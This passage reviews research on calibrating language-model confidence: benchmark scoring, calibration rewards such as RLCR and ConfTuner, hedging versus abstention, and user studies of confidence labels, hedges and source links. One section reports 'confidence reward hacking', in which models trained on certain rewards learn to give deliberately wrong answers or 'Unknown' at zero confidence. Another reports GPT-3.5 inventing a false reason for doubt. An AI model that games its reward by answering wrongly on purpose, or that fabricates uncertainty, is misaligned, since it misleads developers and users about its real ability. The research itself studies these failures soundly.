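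Later training could teach the model to answer "I don't know", but the usual scoring discourages this. Most of the popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so even a guess with a 5% chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three quarters wrong. It still scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which abstained often and made far fewer errors. Developers use such scores to choose models and training methods, so a method that reduces errors but also slightly lowers accuracy looks worse.

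The same rule, with one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one, often serves as the reward in reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a program scores a model's attempts and adjusts the model towards those that score well. A model with a 60% chance of being right earns an average of 0.6 points whether it states 60% confidence or 100%, so the reward does not train it to state its confidence accurately. Human raters' preference for assertive answers also pushes the stated confidence upwards.

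Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks penalize errors and state the penalty in the question, which they call an open rubric. If a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points, then a guess with probability p of being right scores p − L(1 − p) on average. Guessing therefore beats abstaining only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). This threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1, 75% for a penalty of 3, and 90% for a penalty of 9.

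The researchers tested this on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero, so a program that always answered "I don't know" would have beaten them. The researchers then had each model answer twice and abstain if its answers disagreed. This safeguard lowered every model's accuracy under ordinary scoring, but raised every model's score at every penalty under open rubrics. The result at a penalty of zero is weaker evidence, because there the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

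### Paying for accurate confidence

A developer can also change the training reward itself. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state a numerical confidence with each answer, and reward it by a formula in which correctness is 1 or 0:

reward = correctness − (stated confidence − correctness)²

Reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR) subtracts the Brier score of each answer from its reward. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability.

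If the model with a 60% chance of being right states 60% confidence, it scores 1 − 0.4² = 0.84 when right and −0.6² = −0.36 when wrong, for an average of 0.6 × 0.84 − 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.36. If it states 100%, it scores 1 when right and −1 when wrong, for an average of 0.20.

| Stated confidence | Average reward for correctness alone | Average RLCR reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| 30% | 0.60 | 0.27 |
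| 60% | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 80% | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| 100% | 0.60 | 0.20 |

If an answer has probability p of being correct and the model states confidence q, the average RLCR reward is p² − (q − p)². The subtracted term is zero when q equals p, so the model earns the highest average reward for a given answer by stating its confidence accurately. Since p² grows with p, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct.

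Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from several paragraphs. They removed at least one necessary paragraph from two thirds of the questions, so the model would often have good reason to doubt its answers. When rewarded only for correctness, the model got 63.0% right, with a calibration error of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. Those figures fit a model that claims almost total confidence in everything. With RLCR, it got 62.1% right, while calibration error fell to 0.03 and AUROC rose to 0.69. A separate run on mathematics problems reduced calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10 with hardly any loss of accuracy.

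RLCR also makes the model reason about its uncertainty before it states its confidence, but this accounts for only part of the gain. When the researchers asked the model trained only for correctness to reason the same way, its calibration error fell from 0.37 to 0.34. When they told the RLCR model to skip this reasoning, its error was still only 0.09.

A single answer with a percentage leaves out what else might be true. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani et al., 2026) extends RLCR to several answers, each with its own confidence. For an underweight patient with a fever who was coughing up blood, the model listed tuberculosis at 40% and pneumonia and bronchitis at 30% each. On a medical dataset, its sets of three diagnoses contained more correct ones than three separate answers from a model trained with ordinary RLCR (0.77 against 0.65 on the paper's scale). But its first diagnosis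 was right 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the single-answer model. That lower accuracy may be acceptable for a doctor who wants possibilities to rule out, but probably not for a patient who reads only the first diagnosis.

### Rewards that make wrong answers pay

If a developer drops the correctness term and rewards calibration alone, a model can score better by answering wrongly on purpose. A model with a 60% chance of being right that reports 60% confidence receives an average Brier penalty of 0.24, while a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence receives no penalty. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, July 2026) calls this confidence reward hacking. In the paper's comparison of reward functions, accuracy fell to almost zero on all four datasets when Qwen 2.5 3B, a small model, trained on the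 Brier penalty alone.

An incentive to answer wrongly is harder to notice when the reward still includes a correctness term. If the developer doubles the Brier penalty, a deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence earns a higher expected reward than a real attempt whenever the model's chance of being right is below 50%. On a version of HotpotQA with missing paragraphs, this reward reduced accuracy from 63% to 53% on easy questions and from 21% to 10% on hard ones, compared with a reward for correctness alone. It did no visible harm on one set of mathematics problems but reduced accuracy to almost zero on another. In some cases the model had learned to answer "Unknown" with 0% confidence.

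Tan and colleagues work out which rewards are safe from this problem, and RLCR's is among them. Training with it stayed within about two percentage points of correctness-only training at every difficulty level. But a safe reward doesn't guarantee good training. A hybrid of the Brier score and a logarithmic rule, which they also prove safe, lowered the same model's score by between 13 and 20 points on one of the mathematics sets. They also designed safe rewards that tilt a model towards overconfidence or underconfidence, and most of the trained models leaned the intended way. A developer who thinks false assurance is worse than needless doubt could use a reward that favours underconfidence.

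### Training without reinforcement learning

*ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adjusts only the stated confidence. The model answers a question, then assigns a probability to each confidence figure from 0 to 100 that it could state. The training penalty is the average Brier score over those figures, weighted by their probabilities. If the answer is wrong and the model gives a 70% probability to stating "90" and 30% to stating "50", the penalty is 0.7 × 0.9² + 0.3 × 0.5² = 0.642. Training shifts probability towards lower figures for wrong answers and higher figures for right ones, and requires knowing only which answers were right.

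Eikema and colleagues aim for faithful wording instead, so they don't need to know which answers were right. They sampled ten answers to each of 5,654 questions about little-known people and works, measured how much the answers agreed, and had another model add a matching hedge to each one. Then they trained the original model on its own hedged answers. In three models, cMFG rose from 0.52 or 0.53 to between 0.71 and 0.79. Asking the models to express uncertainty, without this training, raised it to between 0.55 and 0.59. For the largest model, the gains carried over to two other question sets, and accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points.

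A model that hedged every answer to the same middling degree would score about 0.75 on cMFG, so these figures need to be checked against the answers themselves. In the published examples, the wording ranges from "certain" to "unlikely" and broadly follows how often the model repeats an answer. But some replies are odd. When asked who directed *Two of Us*, for example, the model answered that it was unlikely that Bryan Elsley did. That reply faithfully reflects the model's confidence, but a user who asked for a name would probably prefer "I don't know".

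### Outside the training domain

Users ask many kinds of questions, so calibration that holds for only one kind is of limited use. Researchers test whether calibration carries over by training a model on one dataset and measuring its calibration error on others. RLCR and ConfTuner both used HotpotQA for training, but they used different versions of it and tested on different outside datasets, so the rows below are not comparable with one another.

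| Method and model | HotpotQA before | HotpotQA after | Other datasets before | Other datasets after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| ConfTuner, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| ConfTuner, Ministral-8B | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| ConfTuner, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.25 |

Both methods helped on average, but much less on unfamiliar datasets. An error of 0.21, or 21 percentage points, is too large for a user who takes the stated confidence literally. Training only for correctness raised the error on unfamiliar datasets from 0.40 to 0.46. Damani and colleagues found that on unfamiliar questions, the RLCR model sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that contradicted one another.

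Lee and Lee (2026) tested RLCR independently in *RL-ARC* and found a larger loss of accuracy. A Llama model trained with RLCR got 52% of mathematics problems right, compared with 59% when trained for correctness alone. Their own method asks the model to rate its confidence in its answer and, separately, in its reasoning. The reward penalizes a gap between the two ratings and, when the answer is wrong, also penalizes confidence in the reasoning. This method recovered over half of the lost accuracy and reduced the calibration error on unfamiliar datasets from 0.28 to 0.19.

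Discrimination improved much less. For Qwen2.5-7B, both RLCR and RL-ARC had an AUROC of only 0.54 on unfamiliar datasets, barely better than chance. The models were less overconfident overall, but their confidence was still almost useless for deciding which answers to check.

### Abstaining or hedging

An unsure model can also decline to answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of research by Kalai and colleagues, argues that hallucinations are not inevitable because models can abstain. Yona and colleagues reply that abstention throws away too many right answers. In their simulation, a model answers 75 of every 100 questions correctly, and its confidence is well calibrated and has an AUROC of 0.71. To reduce its wrong answers from 25 to 5, it must also withhold 52% of the right ones, leaving 36 right answers and 59 questions unanswered. With an AUROC of 0.85, it would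 lose about 28% of the right answers. The loss becomes negligible only at 0.95 or above.

How many correct answers a model must withhold to avoid giving wrong ones depends on its discrimination, or how well it can tell the two apart. Yona and colleagues report discrimination values between 0.70 and 0.85 for realistic factual questions and doubt that models can ever separate truth from error perfectly. Meyer and colleagues report higher values in a trivia test, but the models got most of the questions right, so those values rest on very few errors. Other researchers think that models contain a usable representation of truth that better methods could extract. If they are right, models could abstain when they would be wrong and withhold far fewer correct answers.

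For now, Yona and colleagues want models to keep giving uncertain answers, with hedges that reflect how uncertain the models are. They would count only confident errors as hallucinations and treat a hedged error as a hypothesis for the user to check. They use the term metacognition for the ability to recognize one's own uncertainty and act on it. A software agent with low confidence could run a search, or recheck a source that contradicts what the model has learned.

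Some object that users like decisive answers and find constant hedging tiresome. Yona and colleagues respond that a model can flag a single date or line of code and leave the rest alone. They also reject the worry that this work would distract from making models more knowledgeable, since developers already have strong reasons to do that. They admit that a model might learn to sound unsure without reflecting its actual uncertainty, for example by hedging whenever a question mentions an obscure name. Fixed training examples make this worse, because an "I'm not sure" that was accurate when someone wrote it becomes false once the model has learned the fact.

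Under the new definition, a developer could report fewer hallucinations without removing any errors, and a person who acts on a hedged wrong answer is no better off because it isn't called a hallucination. Whether a hedged answer with a 60% chance of being right is better than none depends on what the user will do with it. It may help someone trying to remember a film's director, but could be dangerous to someone measuring a drug dose. Open rubrics can express that difference by setting a confidence threshold below which the model should abstain. Above it, the model can answer and still hedge.

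### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists a rule to express uncertainty among those in the February 2025 version. The rule is a guideline, the weakest kind of instruction in the document, and context alone can override it. The rules against lying and factual errors are one level higher.

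Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, criticize the company's guidance as vague because it only ranks a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. It doesn't specify how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer, so it doesn't establish how sure a model should be before it answers. A model could answer whenever it is more than 50% sure, or only when it is at least 90% sure, and follow the ranking either way.

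Anthropic's constitution, the equivalent document for its Claude models, treats calibration as part of honesty. Under the version published in January 2026, Claude should acknowledge uncertainty or ignorance where it matters and avoid conveying a belief with more or less confidence than it has. That comes close to requiring faithful uncertainty. Leading models are still far from meeting that standard, with typical cMFG scores of 0.5 to 0.7.

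## What users make of confidence scores, hedges and sources

A model whose wording matches its internal confidence can get a high cMFG score even if readers ignore or misread its hedges. A signal is useful if it helps users accept right answers and reject wrong ones. But it may only make them warier of every answer, which reduces overreliance and increases underreliance. Researchers can distinguish these effects only by measuring acceptance of right and wrong answers separately. Suppose users accept 80% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones before the system begins to hedge. If they then accept 75% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones, the hedges have helped them tell right from wrong. If they accept 50% of both, the hedges have only lowered reliance.

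### What "85% confident" means to readers

In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), Warren, Eser and colleagues report interviews, a survey and an experiment on these signals. In March 2025 they interviewed eight Americans aged 16 to 29 who used AI at least weekly. The participants saw mock-ups of a chatbot discussing a medicine's side effects, with one reply marked high-confidence and the next low-confidence.

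All eight people interviewed wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they disagreed about what confidence meant. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One woman thought that high confidence meant the system had already checked its answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several people switched between interpretations during a single interview.

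These interpretations lead to different behaviour. Suppose an answer makes 20 claims about a medicine and is marked "85%". Someone who thinks 85% of the answer is accurate will expect three false claims and may look for them. Someone who thinks there is an 85% chance that the whole answer is right will expect that it probably contains no false claims. Someone who thinks the system has checked its work may not look for errors. That last interpretation is wrong for the usual ways of computing confidence, because neither token probabilities nor agreement between samples checks the answer against an outside source.

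Most of the interviewees preferred percentages to "high" and "low" because numbers seemed more exact. Some objected that a number is vague too if nobody explains how the system calculated it.

Verbal expressions of confidence have similar problems. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer when it opened with different phrases. The rate was 4% for "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's", 92% for "I'm quite sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". These rates are all multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 responses per phrase, so the gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may be due to chance. The gap between "pretty sure" and "quite sure" is probably real, though a designer could easily treat the two as synonyms.

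### Labels, percentages and bubbles

Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 US adults who used a chatbot at least once a month. 79% thought it important to know when a chatbot was unsure about health, compared with 42% for role-play and games. But asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was one of the two least common ways of checking an answer. People more often searched online or reviewed the sources the chatbot gave. About 95% checked answers at least some of the time, but only 14 of the 1,000 always did.

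The experiment, in June 2025, had 5,151 participants. Each one looked at a single screenshot of a question and a chatbot's answer for at least 30 seconds. The question was about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Half of the versions were wrong. The wrong plant advice was to water it every day, for example, and the wrong starting dose was five times the correct one. The answer appeared in one of six designs:

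- no indicator
- a "high" or "low" confidence label under the answer
- the same label in a more prominent chat bubble
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- source icons
- source icons with a sentence that expressed high or low confidence

Warren and colleagues had people rate the accuracy of an answer on a scale from 1 to 5. Ratings averaged 3.77 among people who saw a high-confidence mark and 3.62 among those who saw a low-confidence mark. Right and wrong answers also averaged 3.77 and 3.62, respectively. The researchers found no interaction between confidence mark and correctness, so high-confidence marks raised ratings over low-confidence ones about as much for wrong answers as for right ones. People therefore rated a wrong answer with a high-confidence mark about as accurate as a right answer with a low-confidence mark.

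The choice of design mattered little. Plain labels produced slightly more trust than percentages, and many comparisons with the screenshot with no indicator showed no difference in trust. Once the researchers revealed whether the answer was right, the design no longer had a detectable effect on trust. Among people who had seen a confidence mark, trust rose by 0.45 points if the answer was right and fell by 1.42 if it was wrong.

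Trust fell further after high-confidence marks than after low-confidence ones. Warren and colleagues therefore suggest that designers err towards low confidence, because a confident error breaks an expectation that the mark created. Part of the larger fall may simply reflect that people who saw high confidence started with more trust and had more to lose. The researchers also suggest that confidence marks had less effect on medical answers, but their tests found no significant interaction between topic and confidence level in ratings of accuracy.

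The participants gave ratings but made no decisions, and they couldn't click on a source or ask a second question. The marks were also uninformative, because the researchers put high and low confidence on right and wrong answers alike. Someone who uses a chatbot for months could learn how often its "high"-confidence answers are right, but a person who sees one screenshot can't. The experiment therefore measures first impressions and doesn't show how much an accurate mark would help a regular user.

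### The gap between the model's confidence and the user's

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compares a model's confidence in its answers with readers' confidence in the same answers. In the first experiment, 122 people each read a model's explanations of its answers to 40 questions and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers measured the model's confidence by its token probabilities, which the readers did not see. The table gives the AUROC for the model's confidence and for the readers' estimates, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

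| Model and type of question | Model's own confidence | Readers' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini, short answers | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' probabilities gave useful information about which answers were wrong, but hardly any of it reached the readers. Readers also overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. The researchers chose questions across the whole range of model confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% right, far below what current chatbots achieve on most everyday questions.

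In the second experiment, 179 people read explanations that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", in three lengths. Readers were more confident in an answer when the wording expressed more certainty. They were also more confident in answers with long explanations than short ones, and least confident when they saw only the answer and how sure the model was. The extra text didn't help them judge which answers were correct, as the AUROC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the bare statement.

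Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the ratings where the wording matched the model's confidence, for example when "I am not sure" introduced an answer with a low probability. In this subset, readers' calibration and discrimination were better for all three models than with the original explanations. This is a simulation, since nobody used a system whose wording always matched its confidence, but it is good evidence that readers can interpret a three-level verbal scale when the wording matches.

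### Hedges and decisions

In an early experiment on decisions, Kim, Liao and colleagues (*I'm Not Sure, But*, 2024) gave 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any resource, including web search. One group had no AI. The others saw answers adapted from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, which were right on four questions and wrong on four. For two of these groups, half of the answers began with a hedge, which was in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") and impersonal for the other ("It's not clear, but it seems..."). The researchers placed the hedges without regard to correctness, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one.

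| Group | Same answer as the AI | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58% | 74% |
| AI without hedges | 81% | 64% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 75% | 73% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 78% | 68% |

First-person hedges significantly reduced agreement and raised accuracy, whereas the effects of impersonal hedges were too small to be significant. Because the AI was right on exactly half of the questions, the two columns also give a rough estimate of how people treated right and wrong answers:

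right answers accepted = agreement + accuracy − 50%

wrong answers accepted = agreement − accuracy + 50%

Without hedges, people accepted about 95% of the right answers and 67% of the wrong ones. With first-person hedges, they accepted about 98% of the right answers and 52% of the wrong ones. This split is approximate because the percentages in the table are estimates from separate statistical models, but it fits an exploratory analysis in which Kim and colleagues attributed the gain to people accepting fewer wrong answers.

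Hedges placed without regard to correctness still helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, probably because they prompted people to check. In the first-person group, people reported using their own web search for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. Their accuracy was almost the same on hedged answers (76%) and unhedged ones (74%), so a few hedges may have made them more careful throughout.

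People who saw first-person hedges were less inclined to use the system. They also did no better than the group without AI, which took less time per question. Doubt is very useful when an AI is wrong half the time, but if the AI were right 95% of the time, most of the extra checking would only confirm correct answers.

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) tests more directly whether the placement of hedges matters. In its puzzle task, a person describes a piece, and the AI model GPT-4.1 tries to pick the piece described and places it on a board the person can't see. The researchers showed recordings of such exchanges to 210 people in the UK, who chose whether to accept each move or step in. Each participant saw one of five versions.

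| What the participant saw | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 79% | 78% | 1 point |
| Message plus a precise description of the chosen piece | 79% | 57% | 22 points |
| Description plus hedges on about half of the wrong moves | 74% | 36% | 37 points |
| Description plus hedges based on the model's own uncertainty | 60% | 50% | 10 points |
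| Original message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% | 35 points |

With the original message, participants couldn't tell right moves from wrong ones at all. A precise description helped a lot, even without a confidence estimate, because participants could compare it with the piece they had asked for. Well-placed hedges helped further, but the researchers could place them only because they knew which moves were wrong.

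Hedges based on the model's own uncertainty did harm. Compared with the description alone, they reduced acceptance of correct moves by about 18 points and of wrong moves by only 7. The model's confidence had an AUROC of 0.5 on the moves in this study, so it was no better than chance at identifying errors, but participants deferred to the hedges anyway. In further tests, Poelitz and colleagues filled the board with pieces that resembled the correct one, and errors rose from 19% to 50% while the model's stated uncertainty barely changed. The model often chose a look-alike with almost as much confidence as it chose the correct piece.

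The participants judged recordings and chose what they would do, so people working with the system live might act differently. The comparison is still the clearest evidence here on whether a signal helps people tell good work from bad. Signals that pointed to errors did help, but other signals mostly made people reject good work.

### Stated and observed accuracy

Users may also know how often a system has been right overall. *When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022) tested how this knowledge combines with the model's confidence in single predictions. In the experiment, 1,224 people predicted whether participants in real speed-dating events wanted to see their date again. For each of 40 cases, they made a guess, saw a model's prediction and its confidence, and made a final choice.

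Some participants read that the model had been 60% accurate in earlier tests, and others read 90%. The model's confidence was between 50% and 80% on every case for some groups, and between 80% and 100% for others. After 20 cases, participants learned that the model had got either 55% or 95% of them right.

Displayed confidence affected belief more than behaviour. Among people who received the less accurate predictions in the first 20 cases, those who saw high confidence thought the predictions were about 7 percentage points more likely to be right. They followed them only slightly more often, and that difference may be due to chance. A higher stated accuracy raised this belief by only about 3 points, but it made people who had disagreed with the model switch to its prediction 5.5 points more often. The predictions were the same whichever accuracy was stated, so the stated figure alone caused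 the extra switching.

After people saw the results of the first 20 cases, observed accuracy had the largest effect on every measure except belief in the predictions. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, a 2019 precursor to this experiment, also examined both stated and observed accuracy. Twenty cases are weak evidence of a model's accuracy, since a model that is right 80% of the time has about a 7% chance of getting at least 19 of them right. In the second half of the experiment, every group saw the same predictions, 80% of which were right, so a user who expected 95% again would have relied on the model too much.

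Rechkemmer and Yin averaged their measures over right and wrong predictions, so their results show how much people relied on the model but not whether they relied on it in the right cases. A single accuracy figure, like a fixed warning, can't help people decide when to rely on the model. He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023), in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, found that familiar analogies could make stated accuracy clearer without necessarily improving people's reliance or their joint performance with the system.

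### When human and machine fail on the same cases

Even a perfectly calibrated score that the user understands may not improve decisions. Suppose an AI handles 100 cases. It states 90% confidence in 50 of them and gets 45 right, and it states 60% confidence in the other 50 and gets 30 right. Ana and Ben each use the AI, and the table shows how many cases each would get right without it.

| | 50 cases at 90% | 50 cases at 60% | Total |
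|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 45 | 30 | 75 |
| Ana alone | 40 | 25 | 65 |
| Ben alone | 30 | 40 | 70 |

Ben can follow the AI when it is confident and decide for himself when it isn't. This gives 45 + 40 = 85 right answers, more than he or the AI could get alone. Ana finds the same cases hard as the AI does. If she does what Ben did, she gets 45 + 25 = 70, which is fewer than if she always followed the AI. The score is accurate for both of them, but when it is low, only Ben's own judgment is more accurate than the AI's.

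Researchers call it complementary performance when a person and an AI together do better than either alone. In the study by Steyvers and colleagues, participants chose the AI's answer to multiple-choice questions 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI was right on 39% of those questions. Matching the hedges to the model's confidence made participants better at telling which answers were wrong, but it did not make their own choices more accurate, because they didn't know the right answers either. Poelitz and colleagues describe a similar result from a 2020 experiment by Zhang and colleagues. Confidence scores made people more likely to accept the AI's confident recommendations, but their decisions did not improve, because they also struggled with the cases where the AI was unsure.

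The participants in the experiment by Kim and colleagues had web search and could reach 74% accuracy without AI, so they had a useful way to check answers they doubted. A confidence score may help Ana after all if she can consult a colleague, a reference book or a laboratory test, because she can use the score to decide which cases to check first. Ma and colleagues describe the results of designs that rely on AI confidence as mixed at best. Some of that variation may come from differences in how much participants could find out for themselves.

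### Marking the doubtful passage

A single confidence score also can't show which claims in a long answer are doubtful. One person Warren and colleagues interviewed suggested that a chatbot put the parts that need checking in bold. In a 2025 study by Do and colleagues, which Warren and colleagues cite, highlights that reflected factual accuracy made answers easier to check and increased trust. In another study, by Bo, Wan and Anderson, highlights on uncertain passages reduced overreliance but also made people reject more correct answers.

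A program that highlights text has to decide how much to mark. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) first watched 12 people mark whatever seemed uncertain in AI-written biographies and explanations. They marked single dates, sentences, whole paragraphs, and relations between sentences. One person noticed that a text described something as observed in 1054 but later as first detected in 1968. Each date may look plausible alone, so a program that scores each word separately could miss the contradiction. Both very specific and vague details made readers suspicious. When a subject was unfamiliar, readers tended to doubt everything, so they had no idea where to start.

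Mei and colleagues built U-Lens, a tool that groups uncertain content into passages and ranks them for inspection. It also gives the reader information for judging each passage and options for what to do about it. Eighteen people tried both U-Lens and ordinary confidence cues for checking long answers when they could not check everything. With U-Lens they checked more efficiently, directed their effort better and reported less workload than with the ordinary cues. The sample was small, and the task was to verify text. People reading for another purpose may not open the tool at all.

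Many of the people Warren and colleagues interviewed also wanted a chatbot to explain its doubts. But a convincing explanation may not give the real reason for a doubt. In the second experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, GPT-3.5 explained its correct answer that two carts which collide and stick together have the same velocity. When the prompt told it to sound unsure, it invented a reason for doubt, writing that the carts might not be moving in the same direction, which is impossible if they are stuck together.

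*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes between how plausible an explanation seems, whether it is faithful to the model's computation, and whether it helps the user reach a goal. An unfaithful explanation may be easy to read but give users unjustified confidence. Warren and colleagues cite Sun's work on automated fact-checking as a way to highlight which pieces of evidence contribute to a model's uncertainty, which would give users something specific to check.

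### Sources that users do not open

A link to a source lets a user check a claim without knowing how confident the model is. The people Warren and colleagues interviewed valued sources as proof, and some took a link as a sign that the chatbot had done research. They also described links to websites that didn't exist, and said they might not read a source when in a hurry.

People report using sources much more often than they open them. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, participants clicked on at least one link for 31% to 35% of answers, depending on the group, but said they had relied on their own reading of the linked sources for 64% to 72%. Some may have counted reading the list of links as reading the sources. One participant assumed an answer was right if a link's title agreed with it.

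Opening a source may not be enough to find an error either. In a pilot reported in *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 21 people each reviewed three AI recommendations for everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock. One recommendation contradicted its supporting source, and only one person noticed. Six people noticed that another recommendation broke a requirement stated in the task, an error they could find without consulting a source.

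The main experiment, with 180 people, used only recommendations that broke a requirement. Every paragraph had a button for its sources. When working with AI, 143 participants said they always or often compared options and checked details. Half of the participants first answered two questions from the assistant about their preferences. Compared with the other half, they spent less time reviewing its recommendations and accepted more of them unchanged, although they did not report more trust in the assistant. Zheng and colleagues suggest that answering the questions made people feel understood and therefore less inclined to check.

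Sources can still help people who read them. In a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues, as summarized by Warren and colleagues, sources made people more confident in their answers. Checking the sources helped people judge when to rely on the AI, but some overreliance remained. Designers can make checking easier by putting the relevant passage next to the claim. The interviewees preferred excerpts in a dropdown to links and pop-ups, because an excerpt shows which words are supposed to support the claim.

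## Notices and documents that state a system's limits

Confidence scores, hedges and source links apply to a single answer. Developers also publish information about the system as a whole, in explanations shown before first use, standing disclaimers such as "AI can make mistakes", instructions, and technical documents known as model cards and system cards. These describe general performance, so users still have to judge each answer themselves.

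| Signal | Usual contents | Main readers | What it leaves open about a particular answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-use explanation | The system's purpose, how to read its output, a few examples | New users, usually once | Whether this case resembles the examples |
| Standing disclaimer | A general warning, sometimes with advice to check | Everyone, at every use | Whether this answer is more doubtful than the last |
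| Usage instructions | Intended purpose, suitable conditions, known failures | Buyers and the organizations that run the system | Whether present conditions count as suitable |
| Model or system card | Test results, intended uses, known weaknesses | Developers, researchers, regulators | How the test results apply to this question |

### Expectations before first use

Google advises designers to explain a product's limits before people start to rely on it. Google PAIR's *Set the right expectations* compares two introductions to an app that identifies plants. The recommended one states that the app covers more than 400 plant types native to the United States and can determine whether they are safe for adults, cats and dogs. The discouraged one promises a pocket-sized botanist that can identify any plant. The recommended introduction lets the owner of a tropical houseplant see that the app isn't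 designed for it. Although a single mistake could lead to someone being poisoned, it still gives no error rate for the plants the app covers.

Google argues that a warning may lower trust in a single prediction but increase use in the long run, because users who don't expect perfection are less likely to be disappointed. Experiments with robots give this some support. Paepcke and Takayama (2010), in *Judging a bot by its cover*, set either high or low expectations for 24 people before introducing each of them to one of two robots, Pleo or AIBO. Those with lower expectations were less disappointed and rated the robot's competence more highly, contrary to theories of self-fulfilling prophecy and confirmation bias, which predicted that people who expected more would see more. Each of the four combinations of robot and expectation had only about six people. The result also concerns satisfaction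 more than calibration, since a modest introduction improved people's opinion of a robot that was no more capable.

Laurel Riek, a computer scientist at UC San Diego, had people hang a large banner with a mobile robot that she had programmed to make mistakes, such as dropping its end of the banner. According to UC Santa Cruz's *Robotic etiquette*, people who had heard that the robot might malfunction recovered more quickly from its errors.

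Early expectations may also affect how people respond to a later explanation. In *Expectations, Explanations, and Embodiment*, Yadollahi, Doğan and colleagues (2025) showed people a short video of a robot working in a restaurant, either flawlessly or with failures such as interrupting a customer and shutting down mid-task. In the main experiment, 415 people then watched the same robot fail at a different job in a museum. When Furhat, a stationary robot with an animated face, apologized and gave the cause of each failure, people viewed it more favorably, especially if the first video had lowered their expectations. The same kind of apology made little difference for Pepper, a humanoid with a fixed face. Dennler, Ruan and colleagues point out in *MUFaSAA Dataset* that people whose expectations are too low expect a robot to be useless, which could lead them not to use it for tasks it would do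 well.

### A limitation notice for a skin-cancer detector

The online study of skin lesions by Ventura and colleagues tested whether an explanation of a system's limits improves calibration. Each of the 418 participants judged 15 AI assessments. Beside each image they saw a melanoma score from 0 to 100, a reliability score for how closely the image resembled the model's training data, and a map of the areas that influenced the prediction most. Everyone first learned how accurate the system was overall. The researchers then varied the rest of the introduction:

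- no examples
- two examples of confident predictions
- two examples of unconfident predictions
- one example of each
- one example of each, plus a limitation notice

The notice showed that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could greatly change the prediction, even though the lesion was the same. Check questions confirmed that people who saw this notice had taken in different information from the other groups. Yet they rated their trust in single predictions at 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.67 in the group without examples, and estimated the AI's accuracy about 6 percentage points higher.

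One possible reason is that people took the admission as a sign of honesty. Another is that they had received more information, since the group that saw one example of each kind but no notice did not differ significantly from either group. On a longer questionnaire about trust in the system as a whole, the difference between the notice group and the no-examples group disappeared once the researchers accounted for participants' general readiness to trust AI and a few other traits.

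Ventura and colleagues measured calibration by calculating how far people's ratings were from six measures of the AI's performance. The limitation group differed significantly from the group without examples on three of the six measures for trust and four for estimated accuracy. The researchers consider their hypothesis partly confirmed but call the differences inconsistent. The set of 15 cases a person saw explained about 31% of the variation in the gap between trust and performance, while the introduction explained about 3%. Part of this difference is due to the method, because the gap is calculated using the AI's performance on those cases.

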